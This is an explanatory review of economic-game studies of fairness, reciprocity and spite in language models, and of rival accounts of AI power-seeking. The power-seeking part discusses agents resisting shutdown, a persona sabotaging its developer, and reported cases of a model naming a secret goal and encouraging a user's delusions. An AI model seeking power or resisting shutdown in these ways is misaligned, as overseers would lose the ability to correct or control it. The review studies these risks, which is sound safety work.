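# Which Human Social Motives Language Models Inherit from Human Text

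## How games are used to infer a player's motives

Large language models learn to produce text by predicting it, from a very large body of human writing. The people who wrote it share with strangers, return favours, take revenge and compete for rank, and they write about all of these things, so a model may pick up some of the same motives. To find out which, researchers have borrowed the games that economists use to measure motives in people. The answer matters for AI safety because there are two rival accounts of why an AI system might seek power. One is that it would learn to want power from human characters in its training text. The other is that any capable system with a goal would seek power regardless of its training text, because power helps with almost any goal.

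A motive here means a stable weighting of outcomes for oneself and others that predicts a player's choices across differently worded situations. Using the term this way does not imply that the player has or lacks feelings.

Suppose a model and another player have 100 points to divide. The other player proposes to keep 80 and give the model 20. The model can accept this split or refuse it, which leaves both with nothing. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) put this choice to language models with nine offers, from 10 to 50 points. A player who cares only about its own points would accept all of them, since even 10 points is more than nothing. If a model understands the rules and still refuses an offer, its choice depends on something besides its own score, and the highest offer it refuses is a rough measure of how much.

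The inference depends on the game being simple. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) points out that in each of the standard games, one player has an easily spotted option that is best for a selfish person whatever anyone else does. Someone who passes it up has probably done so on purpose. With language models this assumption needs checking, and one way to check it is to test a range of offers. A player who refuses an offer of 50 out of 100 as readily as an offer of 10 is more likely confused than fair-minded.

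### The games and how people play them

The choice above comes from the **ultimatum game**. If both players are selfish, and the proposer knows it, the proposer offers the smallest possible amount and the responder accepts. Real players behave differently. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered an average of 40% of the money and responders refused 16% of offers. The refusal rate is that low mainly because stingy offers are rare. When an offer is below 20%, responders refuse it 40 to 60% of the time.

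The **dictator game** removes the responder's right to refuse. One player divides the money and the other receives whatever is left. A selfish dictator would give nothing, but people give about 28% on average, a figure that Bin Tareaf takes from meta-analyses as the human baseline. The drop from 40% in the ultimatum game to 28% suggests that fear of refusal explains some of the generosity there, but not all of it. Giving in the dictator game also depends heavily on the setup, and Fehr and Schmidt liken the game to testing gravity with a table tennis ball. When an experimenter tripled every gift, all the participants gave something, but when participants had earned their money in a quiz, roughly 90% gave nothing.

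In the **trust game**, an investor can send any part of a sum to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee can return any part of it. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so an investor who expects selfishness sends nothing. In practice, investors send about 50% of the money available to them, and trustees return about 37%. An investor who sends 50 of 100 therefore gets back about 55 of the tripled 150, a gain of only about 5. The trustee's choice is clearer evidence of motive than the investor's, because the investor may be generous, fond of risk or optimistic about the trustee.

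In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In Bin Tareaf's version, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), yet two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. Games with this structure are called social dilemmas. In the human studies that *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses for comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time when they play once. If the game has a known last round, selfish players should defect in that round and, reasoning backwards, in every earlier one. People instead start out fairly cooperative, and their cooperation rate falls to 10 to 20% by the end.

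A **public goods game** is a social dilemma in which four players each hold 20 points and choose how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every player, so a contributor loses 0.6 points for each point contributed, while the group gains. Each player finishes with 32 points if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A selfish player contributes nothing. People contribute about 38% of their points on average, typically starting near half and falling to around 15% after ten rounds.

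**Costly punishment** adds a step in which a player can spend 1 point to take 3 from someone else. A selfish player who will never meet the others again has no reason to do this, but people do it anyway, even on behalf of strangers. In an experiment that Fehr and Schmidt describe, a bystander with 50 tokens watched a dictator divide 100. When the dictator gave less than half, about 60% of bystanders paid to punish. Dictators who gave nothing lost 42 tokens on average. That still left them with 58, more than the 50 they would have had by sharing equally, so the punishment reduced the gain from giving nothing but did not eliminate it.

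### Putting a number on fairness

Economists use the term social preference for caring about other people's payoffs as well as one's own. The best-known way to measure one is due to Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published in 1999. Their subject is inequity aversion, the willingness to give up payoff to reduce a gap between oneself and another person. For two players, the value of an outcome to player i is

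U_i = x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

where x_i is the player's own payoff and x_j the other player's. Only one of the two subtracted terms can be above zero at a time. The weight α measures how much the player minds being behind, and β how much the player minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much (α ≥ β) and that β lies between 0 and 1. A person with β = 1 would throw away a dollar just to be less far ahead, which they consider implausible.

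Take the offer of 20 points out of 100. Accepting leaves the responder 60 points behind, so accepting is worth 20 − 60α. Refusing leaves both with nothing and is worth 0. Anyone with α above one third does better by refusing. The general case works the same way. A responder offered a share s of the pie (below one half) is behind by 1 − 2s, and so refuses when

s − α(1 − 2s) < 0, which is to say when s < α/(1 + 2α).

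With α = 1, the threshold is one third of the 100 points, so the responder rejects 33 points and accepts 34. With α = 0.75, it is 30 points. The threshold stays below one half however large α becomes, so inequity aversion never leads a player to refuse an equal split. α can also be inferred from a player's threshold. For example, a player who starts accepting at 25 points behaves as if α were 0.5.

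The other weight, β, applies when a player is ahead. A dictator who gives away one point narrows the gap by two, so giving is worthwhile only if β exceeds one half, in which case the dictator gives until the shares are equal. The formula predicts gifts of nothing or half. Those are the two most common human choices, but many people give something in between, and Fehr and Schmidt concede that a linear formula does not predict this.

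A weight measured in one game also predicts behaviour in another, which is more useful for studying motives. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who expects the partner to cooperate gets 3 by cooperating. Defecting brings 5 points and a lead of 5 over the partner, which together are worth 5 − 5β. The player therefore prefers to cooperate whenever β is above 0.4. A dictator who gives away half must have a β of at least 0.5, so that dictator should also cooperate with a partner who is expected to cooperate. If the dictator defects instead, the even split did not come from a stable aversion to inequality, or at least not from this form of it.

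Some games reveal nothing about these weights. In one, nine proposers make competing offers to one responder, who can take only the highest. In four countries, the winning offer rose to almost the whole pie within five or six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this happens for any values of α and β, so ruthless play in a market like this is not evidence that a player is ruthless. Even a proposer who hates inequality does better by outbidding the rest, because no single proposer can bring about an equal outcome.

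### Fairness, revenge and spite

The formula can describe a refusal without explaining it, because a single refusal can't show which of several motives produced it. A responder who turns down 20 points may dislike the gap, since refusing leaves both players with nothing instead of 80 points for one and 20 for the other. The same refusal could be negative reciprocity, which means giving up some of one's own payoff to punish unkind treatment. (Positive reciprocity means rewarding kind treatment.) It could also be spite, which means giving up payoff to lower that of someone who has done no wrong, with nothing gained in return. A spiteful responder would give up 20 points to destroy 80 of the other player's, however the offer came about.

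Experimenters separate these motives by changing one feature of the game and leaving the rest alone. For example, they can change the proposer's alternatives. Fehr and Schmidt report an experiment in which a proposer kept 8 and offered 2. When the proposer's only alternative was an even split, 45% of responders refused. When the only alternative was to keep all 10, 9% refused the same offer. Responders chose between the same outcomes in both cases, so a dislike of unequal outcomes cannot explain the difference. The offer looked greedier when the proposer could have chosen an even split.

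Another change to the game stops responders from closing the gap by refusing. In an ordinary game with the same 8–2 split, 56% of responders refused. In the changed version, refusing took 2 from each player, leaving 6 and 0, so the gap stayed at 6. Even then, 19% refused, about a third of the ordinary rate. Fehr and Schmidt interpret these refusals as a taste for punishment.

Experimenters have also let a random device make the offer, so that there is no intention behind it to resent. Refusals become less common but do not disappear. *Testing Theories of Fairness* concludes from a related game, in which players could give to or take from each other, that theories based only on payoffs or only on intentions fail.

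None of this isolates spite, since a vengeful player and a spiteful one both want the proposer to lose. To isolate spite, the other person must have done nothing and the shares must start out equal. The table shows what a player with each motive would do if the motive is strong enough to act on.

| Motive | Another player offers 20 of 100 | A lottery imposes the same offer | Refusing takes 20 from each side, so the gap stays | Shares are equal; paying 1 destroys 3 of a blameless partner's points |
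|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-interest | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Does not pay |
| Inequity aversion | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Does not pay |
| Negative reciprocity | Refuses | Accepts | May refuse | Does not pay |
| Spite | Refuses | Refuses | May refuse | Pays |

Dominance-seeking, which means wanting rank or control over others for its own sake, complicates the last column, because a player who wants to be on top might also pay to destroy a blameless partner's points to get ahead. Starting the player far ahead would help separate this motive from spite, because destroying points would then change nobody's rank. A rank-seeker would have little reason to pay, but a spiteful player would still have one. In the formula, a player who likes being ahead has a β below zero. Fehr and Schmidt believed such people exist but assumed there were none in their model because they thought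 such people hardly affect the outcomes of the games in question. None of these games tests for a desire for control, since none lets one player direct what another does. A standard set of games can therefore show that a player is fair or vengeful but reveal little about whether it wants power.

Playing only once matters because selfish players who expect to meet again may return favours to encourage more of them and retaliate to deter future insults. Fehr and Schmidt call this "weak" reciprocity, and reserve "strong" reciprocity for the kind that persists even when the players won't meet again. The economist Ken Binmore objected that people live among acquaintances and may carry their everyday habits into the laboratory. Fehr and Schmidt accept only part of this objection, that everyday norms shape play. A language model that learned from such people's writing could carry over the same habits,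 though it has even less at stake in future encounters than they do.

### Human behaviour is a spread

There is no single human score to compare a model with. Fehr and Charness (2025) review the evidence in *Social Preferences* and conclude that a large majority of people have social preferences of some kind. The kind varies a good deal. In one experiment, the chooser received 4 regardless of the choice and decided what two other people would get. The most equal option gave the others 8 and 7, and the option with the largest total gave them 14 and 5. Among people who did not study economics, 51% chose the most equal option and 28% chose the largest total. Among economics students, the figures were 26% and 56%.

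Behavior in the ultimatum game varies more across societies than among students. Researchers ran the game in 15 small-scale societies and found average offers ranging from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and where making a living required more cooperation. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, proposers often offered more than half and responders often refused. Accepting a large gift there creates a debt and puts the receiver below the giver, so refusing makes sense as a way to protect one's standing, even though it looks perverse under the formula. Oosterbeek and colleagues compared regions of the world and found differences in how responders behaved but not in how proposers did.

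An average can therefore mislead. Since dictators most often give nothing or half, a model that gave 28 points every time would match the human mean but resemble neither of the largest groups of people. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) notes that language models often find the most common human answer but show much less variety than people do. It also points out that a model can score as "more human" than actual humans on some tests by always giving the most typical answer.

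### Models as players

How a model was trained affects what its choices in a game are evidence of. Developers first train a model only to predict text, which produces a base model. Given the rules of the ultimatum game, a base model might continue with a participant's decision or with another paragraph of instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it to imitate demonstrations of good answers, then optimising it for people's preferences or some other reward. A reasoning model has been trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. If a base model refuses low offers, the habit came from the text, but an assistant's refusals could come from the text, the demonstrations or the rewards, and only a comparison between training stages can distinguish these sources.

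People in these experiments usually play for money they can keep, and larger sums change their behaviour little. In Indonesia, stakes worth three months' income left ultimatum offers unchanged and reduced refusals only slightly. Models usually play for points they cannot exchange for anything. The sample prompt in Affonso, which is typical, lists the points for each combination of choices, shows the earlier rounds and ends with a request for a decision. How people are paid can still affect their choices. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount people sent depended on whether payment was random and whether the partner was simulated.

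Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report in surveys, from revealed preferences, which people show by what they do when something is at stake. When a person refuses real money, that is a revealed preference. A model's refusal of 20 points is closer to a stated preference, because it shows which outcome the model selects when the outcomes are described to it. Descriptions of these experiments are also common in training text, so the refusal may even reflect what the model has memorized about them.

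The choice is still some evidence of a motive, but the inference depends on whether the player's choices are consistent across games. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) gives an example. Suppose people dividing $20 give away between $6 and $9. A model instructed to offer a random amount in that range will reproduce their behaviour perfectly, and a model instructed to be "self-interested but fair" may do so too. If there is only $5 to divide, the first instruction cannot be followed, but the second still can. Only something like the second instruction would count as a motive, and it takes at least two different games to find out which one a model resembles.

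## Two explanations of power-seeking and what each predicts

A person may want a promotion because they like giving orders or because the higher salary would pay off a mortgage. The first motive is dominance-seeking. The second is instrumental power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, access or control to serve some other goal. An AI system could seek power in either way. The persona-inheritance account traces any such behaviour to human-like characters in the training text, and the instrumental-convergence account traces it to the usefulness of power. The two accounts make different predictions about when a system would seek power and what would make it stop.

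### Ambition learned from characters

The persona-inheritance account starts from what it takes to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a short story completed by a base model from Anthropic, where all three researchers work. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has wanted the same job for months. To protect his own ambitions, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this, a model must represent what David wants and what he would do to get it. A model that can do this for a vast number of stories, speeches and forum arguments has a large stock of personas, meaning characters with traits and aims that it can simulate because such characters appear in its training text.

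Post-training then trains the model to play one character, the Assistant, when it talks to users. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about who this character is. If developers reward a reply, the model becomes more likely to portray the sort of person who would have given it. They use this to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, also leads it to say it wants to harm people.

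On this account, the Assistant would have familiar vices, and Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from traits like "ambition, megalomania, paranoia, or resentment". In their example, if the Assistant is a character who believes that people forced it into menial work, a model that portrays this character faithfully may have it resent this and sabotage its developer in revenge. The characters available to the model also include fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclips are a standard example in stories about AI takeover, and it is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded a wish to make them. The phrase implied that the model had a secret goal, so the result shows that the model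 draws on such stories but does not show that it had this goal beforehand.

Power-seeking itself could be an inherited trait. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that a model might have a power-hungry personality that comes from fiction or other training text. He compares it to people who enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than what the mastermind is trying to accomplish. A model like this would seek power even when power was useless to it. The essay also describes dangers from training text that don't involve a desire for power. For example, a model might rebel because it learned from science fiction to expect AI systems to rebel.

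The account explains behaviour after the fact more easily than it predicts it. Human writing contains every kind of character, so there is a persona to fit almost any behaviour. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so the account would also have fit if training on such code had only made models sloppy. Testing the account requires specifying in advance which traits should appear together.

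### Where the Assistant sits among other characters

Models' internal activations also provide evidence that post-training selects an existing character. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, including editors, consultants, jesters and ghosts. Each model gave 1,200 answers per character. The researchers averaged the activations to get a typical pattern for each character, then looked for the directions along which these patterns varied most.

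In all three models, the main direction ran from characters like bards and ghosts to characters like reviewers and consultants. The characters' positions along it were similar across models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant was within 3% of the full range from the professional end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the line from the average character to the default Assistant. This axis largely follows the main direction. In Gemma and Llama, the characters least like the Assistant included the zealot and the narcissist.

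Much of this structure existed before post-training. When the researchers ran the same answers through Gemma's base model, the main directions were nearly identical. The post-trained Gemma had written those answers, so this comparison alone shows only that the base model can tell such characters apart. In a further experiment, pushing base models' activations along the axis made the models favour helpful human characters, such as consultants and coaches, over spiritual ones. In a summary of the research, Anthropic suggests that the Assistant may inherit properties from these human types.

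Post-training only loosely holds models near the Assistant's end of the axis. In simulated conversations, coding requests kept them there, but emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature made them drift away. In one conversation, Qwen hedged at first but later encouraged a user's delusions. Models far from the Assistant's end were more likely to comply with harmful requests, and keeping activations within their normal range cut harmful responses by about half.

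These experiments support the premise that the Assistant is one character among many, but they do not measure a wish for power. A more direct test would be to push a model towards the zealot or narcissist character and see whether it starts to acquire more control than its task requires.

### Whether the character is the whole system

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's goal-directed behaviour the Assistant explains. On one view, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop playing it. They also describe a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, a router might learn to switch to whichever character kept a particular user talking. The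 system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters wanted to.

A coin-flip experiment counts against the strictest operating-system view. The researchers wrote a user's message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a problem about dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the experiment, the base model gave the two results roughly equal chances. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text written as the user. Either the network has acquired those preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits affect other text that the network writes.

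There are two reasons to expect any power-seeking to come mostly from the character. Reusing a simulated person is probably easier for a network than building a new kind of agent, and post-training consists mostly of conversations that a helpful person could have. But agency does not require a persona. Networks that learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, became superhuman without any human games to copy. Marks and colleagues think that much more post-training could allow more of this kind of agency to develop, although they had not found personas to be a worse guide to models' behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Anthropic shapes its models by writing a character for them, so it has a stake in the persona account, and tests by outside researchers would be especially valuable.

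### Power as a means to almost any goal

The instrumental-convergence account does not depend on human characters. Stephen Omohundro conjectured in 2008 that highly intelligent goal-directed systems would tend to seek power. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the more general idea that some intermediate aims improve the chances of achieving many different final goals, so many different intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a plain-language explanation by the AI researcher Alex Turner, compares three systems whose goals are to make paperclips, to get blue pixels on a webcam and to make people look happy. All three have reason to resist shutdown and gain computing power.

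A small example shows why. Suppose an agent can choose *stop* or *continue*. *Stop* leads to a single end state, in which the agent is off. *Continue* leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three other end states. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it enters. The rewards of the states are independent and identically distributed, which means that each is a separate random draw from the same range of values. If the agent cares enough about the future, only the reward in the end state matters, and the best policy is to go to whichever of the four has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so

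P(*continue* is best) = 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4.

*Continue* is usually best because three of the four possible end states lie in that direction, not because the rewards favour staying on. With 99 end states beyond the junction, continuing would be best 99% of the time. An agent that maximised only its next reward would compare the reward for being off with the reward at the junction, and would continue half the time.

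Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this idea into a theory. They define the power of a state s as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in state s, and V\* is the total reward the agent can collect by acting as well as possible from s onwards. γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. E is the average over goals. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three. In this example, *continue* leads to more power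 and is more often the best choice.

The argument works even without random rewards. Any four different rewards can be arranged over the four end states in 24 ways, and the largest reward falls beyond the junction in 18 of them, which is again three quarters. Turner and colleagues use rearrangements like these to prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raise this bound to three quarters for avoiding shutdown in a small environment where, as in the example, shutdown is one of four states in which an agent can remain. They add that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

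### From optimal policies to trained networks

The theorem covers optimal policies, meaning the best possible behaviour for a given reward function, in environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power. Even optimal policies do not always seek power. In one of their environments, the action that leads to more power is best for only a third of reward functions.

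Training a neural network also differs from giving an agent a reward function to maximise. Developers use rewards to adjust the network's parameters, and the resulting network may pursue something else. In a note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* in 2023, Turner called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do. His paper with Tadepalli relaxes the requirement of optimality. It applies to "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing some parameter. This covers more systems, but one still has to show that a particular trained network is retargetable and find out what it is aiming at.

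In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it. Money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe also requires that the agent want power so much that it would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

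Thorstad also questions the counting. Suppose we replace the single off state in the example with nine harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. Nine of the twelve end states now lie behind *stop*, so the same reasoning makes *stop* best three times in four. Thorstad calls a larger network of this kind Dreamland. If agents would go there, developers have a simple way to make them safe. If they would not, because all the sheep-counting states are much the same to them, then the number of end states is not a good guide to what they would do. This objection leaves the theorem intact but undermines its use as a forecast, because a forecast depends on which goals training tends to produce, and the theorem does not address that.

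Amodei considers a version of the argument that does involve training, in which a model is trained on many tasks, gaining power helps with many of them, and the model learns to seek power in general. He replies that this reasoning treats models as if each pursued a single narrow goal, whereas real models inherit many human-like motivations. Post-training can also teach a model how to go about a task instead of leaving it to find any method that works. He still considers misaligned AI a serious risk, but not an inevitable one.

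This depends partly on whether a model acts on its understanding of human values. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do with real access and a real task, but it shows that training gave the model more than a single instruction to work from.

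Both accounts can be true of the same system. In the story, David behaves like an ambitious man, and he also undermines Linda to get the job. A model that simulates human characters will simulate their instrumental reasoning too. To tell the accounts apart, it helps to remove the purpose and see whether the model still seeks power.

### Evolution, imitation and reward

In the 2019 essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argue that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. Steven Pinker makes the same argument in a 2020 conversation with Stuart Russell. Our ancestors who won contests for rank could leave more descendants, so natural selection could favour a desire to win such contests. AI systems have no such ancestry, and on this view intelligence alone does not produce the desire. Turner and colleagues cite both works as examples of the view that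 fears about power-seeking come from treating AI systems as if they were human.

This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence alone produces dominance-seeking. It is weaker against instrumental power-seeking, which requires only a goal and some understanding of what would help achieve it. It also offers limited reassurance about language models, because they train mostly on text by people who inherited the urge to dominate. A model could acquire that urge from the text without any evolutionary history of its own.

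Another possibility is that power begins as a means and becomes an end. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argues for this in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*. Training reinforces behaviour that reliably completes tasks, and many tasks involve gaining power, so training will often reinforce gaining power. Turner concludes that there is a decent chance the system comes to seek power for itself and not just for the user's benefit. Similarly, a miser first needs money to buy things and then comes to want the money itself. This could happen in a network if training favours a shortcut that seeks power directly, which saves the computation needed to work out each time why power would help.

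One reader replied that this "still feels like instrumentality", plus a bias towards a strategy that has usually worked. But a purely instrumental system should stop seeking power when power no longer helps, while a system with the habit would keep seeking it. The idea also differs from persona inheritance, since the habit would come from rewarded tasks and need not bring vanity or resentment.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI systems modelled on the brain, thinks it matters a great deal how a system learns its aims. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he says he worries mainly about "brain-like" reinforcement learning agents, which are very different from language models. A system that imitates people can pick up their restraint along with their skills, but one that chooses actions for their consequences has no such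 default in unfamiliar situations. Its restraint depends on what its rewards have taught it to value. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026) describes the reinforcement learning in current post-training as a "thin layer" of this consequence-driven choice. If that is right, friendly behaviour in today's assistants is weak evidence of how systems that learn mainly from reward will behave.

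Cohen and Hutter similarly argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Most of the counterarguments they address involve some subroutine inside the imitator, similar to the shoggoth. Imitators could still cause lesser harms, because some of the people they might imitate have schemed, bullied and seized power.

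The two explanations are harder to separate when training combines imitation and reward. Heavy reward training might keep the Assistant but gradually change it until it no longer resembles any character in human writing, in which case its motives would have started as inherited ones and become something else.

### Why defection is not a bid for power

Defecting in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma earns a player more points than cooperating, but it doesn't make the player more able to achieve anything afterwards, because the game is over and the points have no further use. Turner and colleagues define power in terms of what an agent can still do from the state it has reached, which here is the same whether the player defected or cooperated. Selfishness or fear of being exploited is enough to explain defection.

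Defection can contribute to a bid for power if points carry over. Suppose the player with more points sets the rules of the next game. An agent might defect to gain control, or cooperate to win allies who would help it gain control later, so neither choice reveals the motive by itself. An experimenter would need to offer control separately from points and vary whether control is useful for the player's assigned goal. A model that gives up points for control only when control is useful looks instrumental, whereas one that gives up points for useless control looks more like a dominance-seeker, provided that it has understood the rules.

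### Predictions that could separate the accounts

Researchers could help distinguish the two explanations by changing how useful power is, looking for other human traits alongside power-seeking, altering how the training text portrays characters, or increasing outcome-based training, which rewards a model for completing a task regardless of the steps it took.

The last two need careful controls. Outcome-based training usually makes models more capable, so a model may seek more power afterwards only because it has become better at spotting useful opportunities. The training can also change the persona, if it rewards behaviour typical of a ruthless person. Changing the stories in the training text may alter a model's goals as well as its character, and under the instrumental-convergence account, new goals can change how useful power is. The table therefore gives the result each explanation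 predicts when other things stay equal. Its last column covers the possibility that models come to value the means they were rewarded for using as ends in themselves.

| Question | Persona inheritance | Instrumental convergence | Means become ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does power-seeking track usefulness? | Only in part; an ambitious character may want useless power | Yes; it stops when power no longer helps | At first; later it continues out of habit |
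| Does it arrive with other human traits? | Yes, such as vanity, paranoia or resentment | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Does it respond to character-related training data? | Yes, strongly | Little, if goals and abilities stay the same | Little, if the rewarded behaviour stays the same |
| Does it grow with outcome-based training? | Only if that training favours a more power-hungry character | Yes, if the system becomes more capable and goal-directed | Yes, especially if gaining power earned rewards |

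## Fairness and generosity in one-shot games

One-shot games give players no reason to build a reputation, so generosity in them can be evidence of an inherited sense of fairness. Many models give half in the dictator game, well above the human average. This may not reflect a stable sense of fairness, because the amount changes with the wording of the instructions and with whose money it is. Some very generous offers also seem aimed at avoiding refusal.

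### Early experiments

The first studies used models to simulate people. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), a model read a short scene in which one named person offered another part of $10, and predicted whether the second person would accept. Smaller models predicted acceptance equally often for fair and unfair offers. The largest model's predictions depended on both the size of the offer and the players' titles. Its simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man 20% of the time.

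Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, proposed using language models as simulated subjects in economics generally. They called the simulated subject *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the self-interested person of economic theory. When they repeated experiments first run on people, they got qualitatively similar results. The 2024 version of their paper used GPT-3.5 and a preview of GPT-4.

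A simulation shows what human behaviour a model can reproduce, but the model may play differently when it isn't asked to imitate anyone. In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024), Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had versions of ChatGPT play the games themselves. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended this to Llama, Gemini, Claude and Mistral models, collecting 50 answers per game from each. Most of the chatbots offered $50 out of $100 in both the dictator and ultimatum games.

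An even split of $100 does not show whether a player cares about equality or about the total, because every split totals $100. Leng and Yuan (2023) avoided this problem in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* by letting the total vary. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, four Llama models and two from Mistral. In each game, the model chose between two outcomes in which each player received 0, 200, 400 or 600 points. For example, it might choose between an equal outcome of 200 points each and one with a larger total, 200 for itself and 600 for the other player. Each model faced all 240 combinations five times.

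Most of the models gave some weight to total welfare, less to equality, and almost none to beating the other player. The more capable models were less self-interested in the GPT and Mistral families but more self-interested in the Llama family. Leng and Yuan suspect that Llama's post-training made the models more goal-oriented, but did not test this.

Studies from 2026 have found larger differences between models. Some still split the money evenly, while others keep almost all of it.

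### Offers with and without the threat of refusal

An ultimatum offer depends on how much the proposer wants to give and how much they think the responder will insist on. A dictator game offer depends only on how much the dictator wants to give. A strategic player therefore offers more when the responder can refuse, while a pure giver offers the same in both games. A selfish player who expects the responder to accept anything also offers the same in both games, but that amount is close to nothing. People seem to be partly generous and partly strategic, since they give 28% of the stake as dictators and offer 40% as proposers.

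Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, made this comparison with ten models. They adapted the instructions from an earlier experiment in Northeast India and used five sums, from 20 to 200,000 rupees (about 24 cents to $2,400). In half the trials, the instructions also said the player already had 493 rupees. Each model answered 150 times in each condition, about 3,000 times in all. The table gives the average share each model gave away across the five sums.

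| Model | Dictator game | Ultimatum game | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% | +11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% | +15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% | +10 |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% | +16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | +4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% | −11 |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% | −27 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% | −30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% | −5 |

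The exact versions of two models are uncertain because the text gives GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but the appendix lists identifiers for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, than in the dictator game, where they can't. Opus 4.1 gave almost nothing in the dictator game, so nearly all of its ultimatum offer looks strategic. GPT-5.1 also offered more in the ultimatum game, but its dictator offer was still three quarters as large. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the textbook selfish player in both games.

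The other five models' lower offers in the ultimatum game are harder to explain. Selfishness, generosity and inequity aversion don't predict them, because the possibility of refusal gives nobody a reason to offer less. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models fail to distinguish the two games. But the instructions may also be responsible. The Indian experimenters wanted to see low offers, so they included advice to offer as little as possible. The advice for the ultimatum game is longer and includes the argument that a responder who wants money should accept anything above zero. A model that follows advice may offer less in the ultimatum game simply because the advice there is more persuasive. People in the Indian experiment offered only 19% on average, about half the usual figure, so the advice may have influenced them too.

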